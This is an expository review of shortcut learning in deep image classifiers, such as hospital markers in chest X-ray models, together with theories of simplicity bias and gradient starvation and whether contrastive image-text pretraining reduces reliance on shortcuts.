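# Shortcut learning in deep networks, and whether pretraining on image-text pairs reduces it

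## What a shortcut feature is and how it makes a model fail

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine-learning models that often goes unnoticed until the models are in use. During training, a model learns to rely on a feature of its input that correlates with the right answer, and it scores well. When the model is then used on data where that correlation doesn't hold, it makes mistakes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases from image recognition, language processing and the screening of job applicants. They argued that many of these cases are symptoms of one problem in deep networks, which are many-layered models that learn their own features from raw data.

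One proposed remedy is to train on images paired with text. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) reported that a network trained on chest X-rays and their radiology reports relied less on shortcuts than one trained on disease labels alone, and forgot them faster under further training. Judging this claim requires knowing what counts as a shortcut and how to tell that a model relies on one. We start with a pneumonia classifier from 2018.

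### The pneumonia classifier

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They held out X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

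The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, which was diagnosed in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Any feature of an image that identified the hospital was therefore also a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9 percent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital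 with 95 percent certainty.

The classifier had learned something about lungs, although Geirhos and colleagues later described it as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". In the original results, it scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, and knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all come from the same one. The pooled score of 0.931 is higher than both because, on the published prevalences, nearly three in four of the patient pairs behind it compare a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A separate network was trained to recognise hospitals, and its success proves that the information was available but not that the pneumonia network used it.

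Zech and colleagues provide better evidence in a further experiment in the same paper. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with 5 percent pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance certainly inflated the score at the training hospitals. It is less certain that it lowered the score in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. However, the networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced set.

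### What the definition takes in and what it leaves out

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not predict it, or predicts the opposite, where people use the model. A core feature is one whose link to the label holds in every setting of interest, such as the diseased tissue in a medical image. Researchers call the unstable link between shortcut and label a spurious correlation. If *S* = 1 marks an image with the shortcut feature and *Y* = 1 marks a patient with the disease, then P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) is well above P(*Y* = 1) in training, but equal to it or lower in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) calls this dataset shift. A shift causes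 errors through a shortcut only if the model relies on the shortcut and the shift breaks the shortcut's link to the label.

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training examples and does poorly on new ones from the same source, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut does well on them. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned location and ignored shape. Both features predicted the correct answer in the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated that the network was meant to use shape.

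The same failure occurred in models trained to detect COVID-19 from real patients' chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of detector that many groups were then publishing. They used data in which every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. They trained a second model on data from hospitals in a single Spanish region, which they expected to be less prone to shortcuts. Both models scored above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other, losing about half of their advantage over the chance score of 0.5.

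A model that scores higher on a held-out test from the same source can do worse on data from elsewhere. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two models. One was trained on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection in which image contrast and sharpness differ between sick and healthy patients. The other was trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where both kinds of patient came from the same hospitals in the same months. The COVIDx model had an internal AUC of 1.00 but scored only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Henry Ford model had an internal AUC of 0.78 and scored 0.75 to 0.79 on every outside dataset.

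Label noise is error in the labels, whereas a shortcut is a feature of the inputs. If a clerk mislabels one X-ray in ten at random, nothing in the images predicts the errors, so the model can't exploit them. But errors that follow a pattern can contribute to a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program marked a patient as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. Zech and colleagues think this may have contributed to the gap in prevalence that made the hospital such a good predictor. Different labelling rules can also make a model seem to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't. Some of the Spanish COVID-19 patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible on the X-ray, so a model might miss them because the image showed no sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the data so that only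 patients with signs noted by a radiologist counted as positive, and the drop in performance remained.

A core feature need not cause the label, either. Cloudy patches in the lung are an effect of COVID-19, but they are still a sound basis for predicting it because the infection clouds lungs in every hospital.

### The causal account

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines shortcut features using causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. In a graph for chest X-rays, an arrow runs from COVID-19 infection to lung opacity, because the infection changes the lung. Arrows also lead from infection to the admitting hospital and from there to the watermark on the X-ray, because some hospitals take in more COVID-19 patients than others and each prints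 its own mark. The number of ribs has no arrows. In the graph for a new hospital that prints no watermark, the arrow to lung opacity remains but the arrow to the watermark is gone.

Two variables are statistically associated when an open path joins them. A path is open if the analysis holds fixed none of the variables along it, except that where two arrows point into the same variable, the path is open only if the analysis holds fixed that variable or one of its effects. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a non-shortcut feature if every open path between it and the disease remains open when the model moves from training to use, and a shortcut if at least one does not. Rib count has no open path to the disease, so a model will discard it given enough data.

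A shortcut can arise in other ways. The feature and the disease may share a cause only in the training hospitals. For example, those hospitals may put frail patients, who are more likely to get pneumonia, on a ward with its own scanner. Or the feature itself may affect the disease in one setting but not in another.

On this account, shortcuts are hard to identify from training data. Lung opacity and the watermark both predict the disease there, and the model uses both. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that only causal knowledge can separate the two. That is slightly too strong, since their essay also describes invariant risk minimisation, a method that compares several settings and should drop features whose link to the label changes between them. But someone still has to choose settings that differ in the right way, which also takes causal knowledge. They advise removing shortcuts before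 training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks. This would not have fixed the pneumonia classifier, because so many regions of the image identified the hospital.

They also admit that their account is informal, because they give no measure of when a path counts as conserved. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. If only the four training hospitals ever used it, and their watermarks and mix of patients stayed the same, the watermark would be a good predictor.

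### Encoding a feature and relying on it

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a vector, a list of numbers called its representation. In DenseNet-121, the network in the COVID-19 study, the list has 1,024 entries. The head, usually a single last layer, turns the vector into a label. In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to bring its predictions on labelled images closer to the labels. Fine-tuning is further training of a network already trained on something else, generally on a smaller labelled dataset. DeGrave and colleagues started with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They replaced its head for 1,000 kinds of object with one that had 15 outputs for chest findings and COVID-19, then trained the whole network on X-rays.

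The division into encoder and head matters because the encoder can represent a shortcut that the head does not use. A model encodes a feature if the feature can be read from the representation, and relies on it if changing the feature changes the prediction. With a simple head, the score is *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the representation, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. The hospital may shift *z* strongly in some direction, but the score does not change if *w* gives that direction no weight. The standard test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen representations to predict, say, the hospital. Probes often succeed. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image representations, cites work in which probes recover patients' sensitive attributes. A successful probe shows that the head could use the feature, but not whether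 it does.

To show that a model relies on a feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues took one COVID-19-positive and one negative X-ray and swapped their left-right markers. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86, about one chance in a million, to −0.01, a probability of about 50 percent. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size a thousand times rarely moved the output as much, so the marker itself was responsible. The test covers only one pair of images, and it shows that the model relied on the marker and also on other features, some of which may have been real signs of disease.

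Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, are easier to produce but harder to interpret. *Mask of Truth* (2025) applied them to a model that detects enlarged hearts and found that it used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker. The paper warns that such methods, which explain one image at a time, may miss a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

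### Measuring reliance

The simplest approach for a whole test set is to sort the images by label and shortcut and compute the accuracy in each group. In an invented set of 2,000 X-rays, for example, 95 percent of the diseased patients and 5 percent of the healthy ones carry a hospital's token, and the model relies mostly on the token.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, token | 950 | 931 | 98% |
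| Diseased, no token | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Healthy, no token | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Healthy, token | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,887 | 94% |

The model's average accuracy is 94 percent, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handles worst, is 20 percent. A model that ignored the token and got 88 percent right in every group would have a lower average accuracy but be far better to use. If its accuracy in each group stayed the same, the first model would get 61.5 percent right at a hospital where half the diseased and half the healthy patients carry the token. It would get 29 percent right at a hospital where the token goes with health as often as it used to go with disease.

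To form the groups for worst-group accuracy, someone must already suspect the shortcut, and the groups that matter are small. A low score also doesn't show whether the model relies on the shortcut or the cases are difficult, since patients without the token might have milder disease that any model would find hard to diagnose. Aligned and reversed test sets avoid this last problem by using the same patients twice. The experimenter places the shortcut so that it points to the right label in the aligned set and the wrong label in the reversed set. The patients are equally hard to diagnose in both, so a gap between the two scores comes from the shortcut.

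An AUC near 0 on a reversed set, which is easy to misread, means the model has learned a signal that separates diseased patients from healthy ones. Suppose a model's score is *c* + 3*m*, where *c* is its reading of the lungs, between 0 and 1, and *m* is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. In the aligned set, only the diseased patients have the token, so they all outrank the healthy ones and the AUC is 1. In the reversed set, only the healthy patients have it, so the model ranks every pair of one diseased and one healthy patient in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0. A model that had learned nothing would order the pairs at random and score about 0.5 on both sets. Getting every pair wrong takes as much information as getting every pair right, since reversing the ranking would make it perfect.

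Zhang and colleagues split healthy people's X-rays at random into two classes, altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, and trained networks to tell the two apart. These networks had no disease to learn from, and their AUC on unaltered COVID-19 images was between 0.47 and 0.56. When the team altered the positive patients' images, the AUC was 1.00, and when it altered the negative patients' images, the AUC was 0.00. Palepu and Beam trained a supervised network on X-rays with watermarks that gave away the label. It scored 1.000 when the test watermarks matched the labels in the same way and 0.001 when they were reversed. The network had also learned to detect disease, since it scored 0.872 on images with no watermark, but the watermark outweighed everything else when present.

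AUC can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If every image in a test set carries the token, the model above adds 3 to every score. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off of 2 would now call every patient sick. A shortcut can go undetected in this way when a model is tested within a single hospital, where all the images share one signature.

### Cases that strain the definition

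Cows usually stand on grass, and networks trained on ordinary photographs use the grass to recognize them. Geirhos and colleagues note that these networks misclassify a cow on a beach. "Spurious" is an odd word for the link between cows and grass, which is natural and holds in most places where people photograph cows. People use context too, but their accuracy drops much less when it is missing. On the causal account, whether grass is a shortcut depends on the settings in which the model must work. Grass is not a shortcut for a camera that only watches pastures, but it can be for a phone app that must work on beaches. Often the link only weakens, for example from 95 percent of cows on grass to 70 percent. The strict definition does not cover this case, since grass still predicts cows. However, a model that relies on grass as heavily as the old rate justified will make needless mistakes on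 the 30 percent of cows that are not on grass, and measuring accuracy by group will reveal them.

Treatment devices are harder to classify. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the conspicuous tube instead of the collapse, which can be subtle. In any hospital, a collapsed lung leads to a diagnosis, which leads to a drain. If the settings of interest are hospitals, this path is the same in all of them, so the drain counts as a sound predictor under the definition. Yet the model would be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains and the doctor wants to know who needs one. The definition does identify the drain as a shortcut if the settings also include the stage of care, because there is no path from collapse to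 drain before diagnosis.

Testing a model at other hospitals does not catch a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in similar ways in both of their datasets, so some of their models' remaining performance on outside data may have had nothing to do with the lungs. Similarly, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs would score well at ten outside hospitals if their patients had already been treated. It would score poorly on patients with collapsed lungs and no drain.

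## Why networks learn shortcuts before better features

Location and shape predicted the label equally well in Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon pictures, so predictive power can't explain why the network learned location rather than shape. The explanation depends on how easily a network can extract each feature and how extracting one affects the rest of training.

### Predictivity and availability

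In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called these two properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately. Predictivity is the share of examples in which a feature points to the right label. For a feature *z* that tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, this is ρ = P(*y* = sign *z*). Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. It has no such general formula, so the team built data in which they could set it.

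Each example began as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The team multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input values and added the two results. Amplifying the shortcut made it more available without changing how often it predicted the correct label. The core feature predicted the correct label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut did so between 50 and 90 percent of the time. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. The team therefore measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

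When both features were right equally often, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was right less often. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

The same thing happened with images. The team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor. The team also tested Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of bird type in the training data, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird,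 removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images.

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory that treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. In this theory, availability does not bias linear networks. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*·μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. A predictivity of 90 percent corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85 percent to μ = 1.04, so a ReLU network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature were amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The theory predicts the direction of the bias better than its size, because it relies on several approximations and the sensitivities to the two features first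 differ in their ninth derivative.

Outside such constructed data, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose when the experimenters strengthened that correlation.

### Simplicity bias

A feature can be easy to extract because it is amplified or because it needs only a simple rule. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, and researchers had mostly praised it as a reason why networks don't overfit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the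 other needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four pieces.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks on examples with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they scrambled features across the test examples to remove their information about the label. The networks still ranked the examples perfectly when every slab feature was scrambled, but their ranking fell to chance when only the linear feature was scrambled, even with 249 slab features intact. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100 percent accuracy using the slab features, so the slabs weren't too hard to learn.

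The team repeated the test on images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard networks, including the DenseNet-121 design that DeGrave and colleagues used for COVID-19, relied entirely on the digit. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four classified 95.4 percent of them correctly.

In a further experiment, the linear feature allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each of several 7-slab features allowed 100 percent. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95 percent on new examples. Their training accuracy was 98 to 99.9 percent, so they had fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature wasn't enough to classify, probably by memorising them.

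All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Researchers build datasets in which the features are obvious because nobody has a general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. "Simple" has no agreed definition either. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several from the literature, including low spatial frequency, learnability by a model with few parameters, and being easy to read from an untrained network. If "simple" just means whatever networks learn first, simplicity bias can't explain why they learn it first. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their definition before training, but that definition is hard to apply to a hospital watermark.

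A practical check is whether a model too small for the real task can learn the shortcut. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) gave each of 200 classes of photograph its own artistic texture. A network with a single small convolutional layer classified 70 percent of the textured test images correctly, but only 8.5 percent when trained and tested on the ordinary photographs.

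### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error, so once an easy feature has made the error small on most examples, those examples contribute little to learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki et al., 2018) coined the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020) developed the theory.

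A model with two features illustrates this. The core feature *c* is always 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The shortcut *s* is 3 or −3, and its sign matches that of *c* in 90 percent of the images. The other 10 percent are counterexamples. The model's score is *w*ₛ*s* + *w*꜀*c*, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) turns it into a probability that the patient is sick. The error on an image is 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. At each step, every weight changes by the learning rate, 0.5, times the average of error × feature × label over all images, where the label is 1 for sick and −1 for healthy.

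Both weights start at zero, so the error is 0.5 on every image. In the first step, the core weight grows by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The shortcut weight grows by 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.60, where the 0.1 is subtracted for the counterexamples. Images with a correct shortcut now have a score of 0.25 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.05 in favour of the right label, so their error drops to 0.11. The average error over all images is 0.19, so the core weight gains only 0.09 in the second step. Without the shortcut, it would gain 0.22.

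| Step | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Probability of correct label, shortcut right | Probability of correct label, shortcut wrong | Core weight if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 89% | 18% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 90% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 91% | 18% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 92% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 93% | 32% | 1.55 |
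| 20 | 0.48 | 1.50 | 95% | 51% | 2.22 |

A model given only the core feature classifies every image correctly after one step. When the shortcut is also present, the model gets every counterexample wrong until step 20. If training stopped before then, the model would score 90 percent on new images from the same source and 0 percent on a reversed test set.

The counterexamples correct this model because their large errors keep the core weight growing and eventually shrink the shortcut weight. Without them, the shortcut and core weights would grow in a fixed ratio of 3 to 1. The score for the right label on a reversed image would then be *w*꜀ − 9*w*꜀ = −8*w*꜀, so the model would misclassify the image however long it trained. A large network may keep relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples exist, since it can memorise them, as the networks in the 7-slab experiment seem to have done.

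Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength when a network minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and the one in the example above. Their proof also approximates the network as linear in its weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

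If confident predictions cut off learning, penalising confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the size of the network's scores. They used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy on the test set, and the penalty raised it to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on grey digits. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the team tuned the penalty with access to the test setting.

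*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) makes two criticisms of the gradient starvation explanation. The first is that Pezeshki and colleagues never directly show the gradients shrinking during training. The second is that other researchers have found that optimisers that don't use gradients also arrive at simple solutions, perhaps because simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. If the bias survives without gradients, starvation can't be the whole cause, but it could still determine how long a network takes to move beyond the shortcut.

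### When the core feature alone would suffice

Some explanations of shortcut learning assume that the core feature is noisy, which makes the shortcut useful. Others assume that predicting the label from the core feature takes a complicated rule. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) removed both assumptions in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their tasks, a linear rule predicts the label perfectly from the core feature, while the shortcut is sometimes wrong. They found two reasons why models still rely on the shortcut.

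The table above illustrates the first, which Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew. Their simplest dataset has the same four combinations of label and shortcut. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on it approaches a classifier that ignores the shortcut. But the early steps build the majority's correlation into the weights, and the later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. They prove that the shortcut's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving the share requires squaring the training time. They also prove that the share shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

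To isolate this effect in real networks, researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that indicated the right label in one copy and the wrong label in the other. They then duplicated the images with the correct shortcut until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut, even though duplication added no new images.

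The second reason, geometric skew, would remain even with unlimited training. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the classifier that separates all the training examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In tests on digits and small photographs, separating more examples with core features alone required larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain more odd cases. The few examples that contradict the shortcut therefore need much smaller core weights than the whole dataset does. Using the shortcut for the majority and a small core component for the rest keeps the total weights smaller than using core features alone.

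Let *r* be the size of the core weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a shortcut with values 1 and −1 has a weight between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers an image's score by at least 1.2. This is enough to misclassify an image at the required margin of 1. As the correlation disappears, *r* approaches 1 and the upper limit approaches zero.

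Within this family of easy tasks, linear models don't rely on the shortcut when neither skew is present. Medical imaging tasks are rarely this easy. The signs of pneumonia on an X-ray can be ambiguous, which is another reason a model may rely on which hospital the image came from.

### A shortcut of one pixel

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) took the idea to an extreme by changing just one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They wanted a way to stop others from training models on people's images without permission. For each class, they searched for the pixel position and colour that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images, then gave every image in the class that same pixel.

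A ResNet-18 trained on the unaltered images classified 94.0 percent of the test images correctly. Trained on the altered images, it classified 15.6 percent correctly, where chance is 10 percent. DenseNet-121 fell from 94.1 to 11.5 percent. More capacity didn't help, as networks of one design with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights all scored between 15 and 22 percent. When the researchers moved the altered pixels onto other images, the ResNet-18 predicted the class associated with the pixel in 72 percent of cases. A network trained on clean images classified 99.5 percent of the altered ones correctly, so the photographs were still usable.

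This result limits how far size can explain availability. A single pixel is as small as a feature can be, but its position and colour never vary within a class, and a very simple rule can detect it. It also had no counterexamples, and the two-feature model never recovers under that condition. Randomly distorting the training images and blanking out parts of them made the pixel less dependable and raised accuracy sharply, to 79.7 percent.

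Wu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained first on clean CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on the altered images still learned to rely on the pixel.

### What shifts the balance

More training data can make a network rely less on unreliable cues, or more. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression: the best rule is the one that minimises the bits needed to write down the rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to write down and is right 90 percent of the time, while a core rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per image, so the core rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 1,900 images. If the shortcut is right 99 percent of the time, the core rule needs about 11,100 images to overtake it, and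 if the shortcut is always right, the core rule never does. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that a small dataset can protect a model from an unreliable cue when that cue is more complex than the reliable one.

Paren's experiments also examine the effect of training time. The label in his data depends on whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones, so he can make a feature less available by adding bits and less predictive by adding noise. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noise better than plain multilayer networks but were worse at learning complex features, even highly predictive ones. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could slow learning enough to lower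 its final accuracy. The comparison between architectures is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

The choice of optimiser can also affect whether a network relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, with Muon, a newer method that makes networks learn features more evenly. The test images were digits with a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

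Theorists disagree about whether SGD favours shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that the randomness of small batches favours core features, while computing each update from the full dataset favours shortcuts. But *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network trained on batches learns the shortcut first. The proof requires large batches, which may partly explain the difference.

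### Never learned, or learned and ignored

The encoder may learn the core feature well while the head gives it too little weight, whereas starvation implies that the network fails to learn the feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that a popular repair method, which retrains only the head, depends on the encoder having learned the feature, and that this assumption has lacked a theoretical justification.

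The scrambling tests measure what affects the output, so they can't show what the encoder represents. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights from a 3-slab feature into the hidden units barely move from their starting values, which means the representation hardly contains that feature. However, the proof covers only a small, fixed number of training steps. The coloured digits show that a network can represent both features at once. The network trained with the confidence penalty mostly used the digit's shape when both shape and colour were present, but when given only the colour, it used colour just as an ordinary network did.

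A direct test would be to freeze the encoder and train a new head on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the new head does about as well as a network trained without the shortcut, the encoder had learned the core feature and the old head was not using it. If the new head does no better than one trained on a copy of the encoder saved before training on images with the shortcut, that training did not improve the encoder's representation of the core feature. This second comparison is especially important for pretrained encoders, which may have learned the core feature earlier from other data.

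LaBonte and Muthukumar's model suggests that both accounts can be right under different conditions. The label in their data depends on whether two input bits differ, which no linear rule can capture, while a third bit usually matches the label. The network learns the third bit exponentially fast and then classifies most examples by a wide margin, which hinders learning of the other two. When counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. When counterexamples make up a constant share of the data, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of hidden units.

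## How contrastive image-text training works and why it might weaken shortcuts

Contrastive image-text pretraining is a harder task than predicting a label, so after a network learns a shortcut, there may be more error left for other features to reduce. Training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder so that they produce similar vectors for an image and its own text, but not for mismatched images and texts. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned this way from images and captions on the web, and researchers now use its name for other models of the same design. Palepu and Beam used the design for their chest X-ray network.

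### Matching images with texts

Training works on a batch of *K* image-text pairs at a time. The similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between image *i* and text *j* is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give the usual loss, which can be written as

*L* = −(1/2*K*) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ) + ln( e^(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

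The fraction inside the first logarithm is the probability that the model picks the right text for image *i* from the *K* texts in the batch. The fraction inside the second is the probability that it picks the right image for text *i* from the *K* images. The temperature τ is a positive number, and lowering it makes small differences in similarity matter more. Dividing by 2*K* averages over all the guesses. A model that gives every pair the same similarity is right with probability 1/*K*, so its loss is ln *K*.

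Here is an invented batch of three X-rays and their reports, with τ = 0.2. The first three columns of numbers are similarities.

| | Report 1: fluid around left lung | Report 2: enlarged heart | Report 3: normal | Probability of right report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 94% |
| X-ray 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% |
| X-ray 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Probability of right X-ray | 87% | 79% | 67% | |

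For X-ray 1, the similarities divided by τ are 4, 1 and 0, so the probability of the right report is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.94. The average loss is 0.29 for matching X-rays to reports and 0.26 for matching reports to X-rays, so *L* = 0.28, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 at chance. Each training step raises the similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. As in supervised training, the adjustment is proportional to the remaining error, so X-ray 3 moves towards its report more strongly than X-ray 1 does.

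Palepu and Beam trained on batches of 32. They made two copies of each X-ray and randomly altered each one, for example by cropping, flipping or blurring it. Their loss trained the model to match each copy with the report and the two copies with each other.

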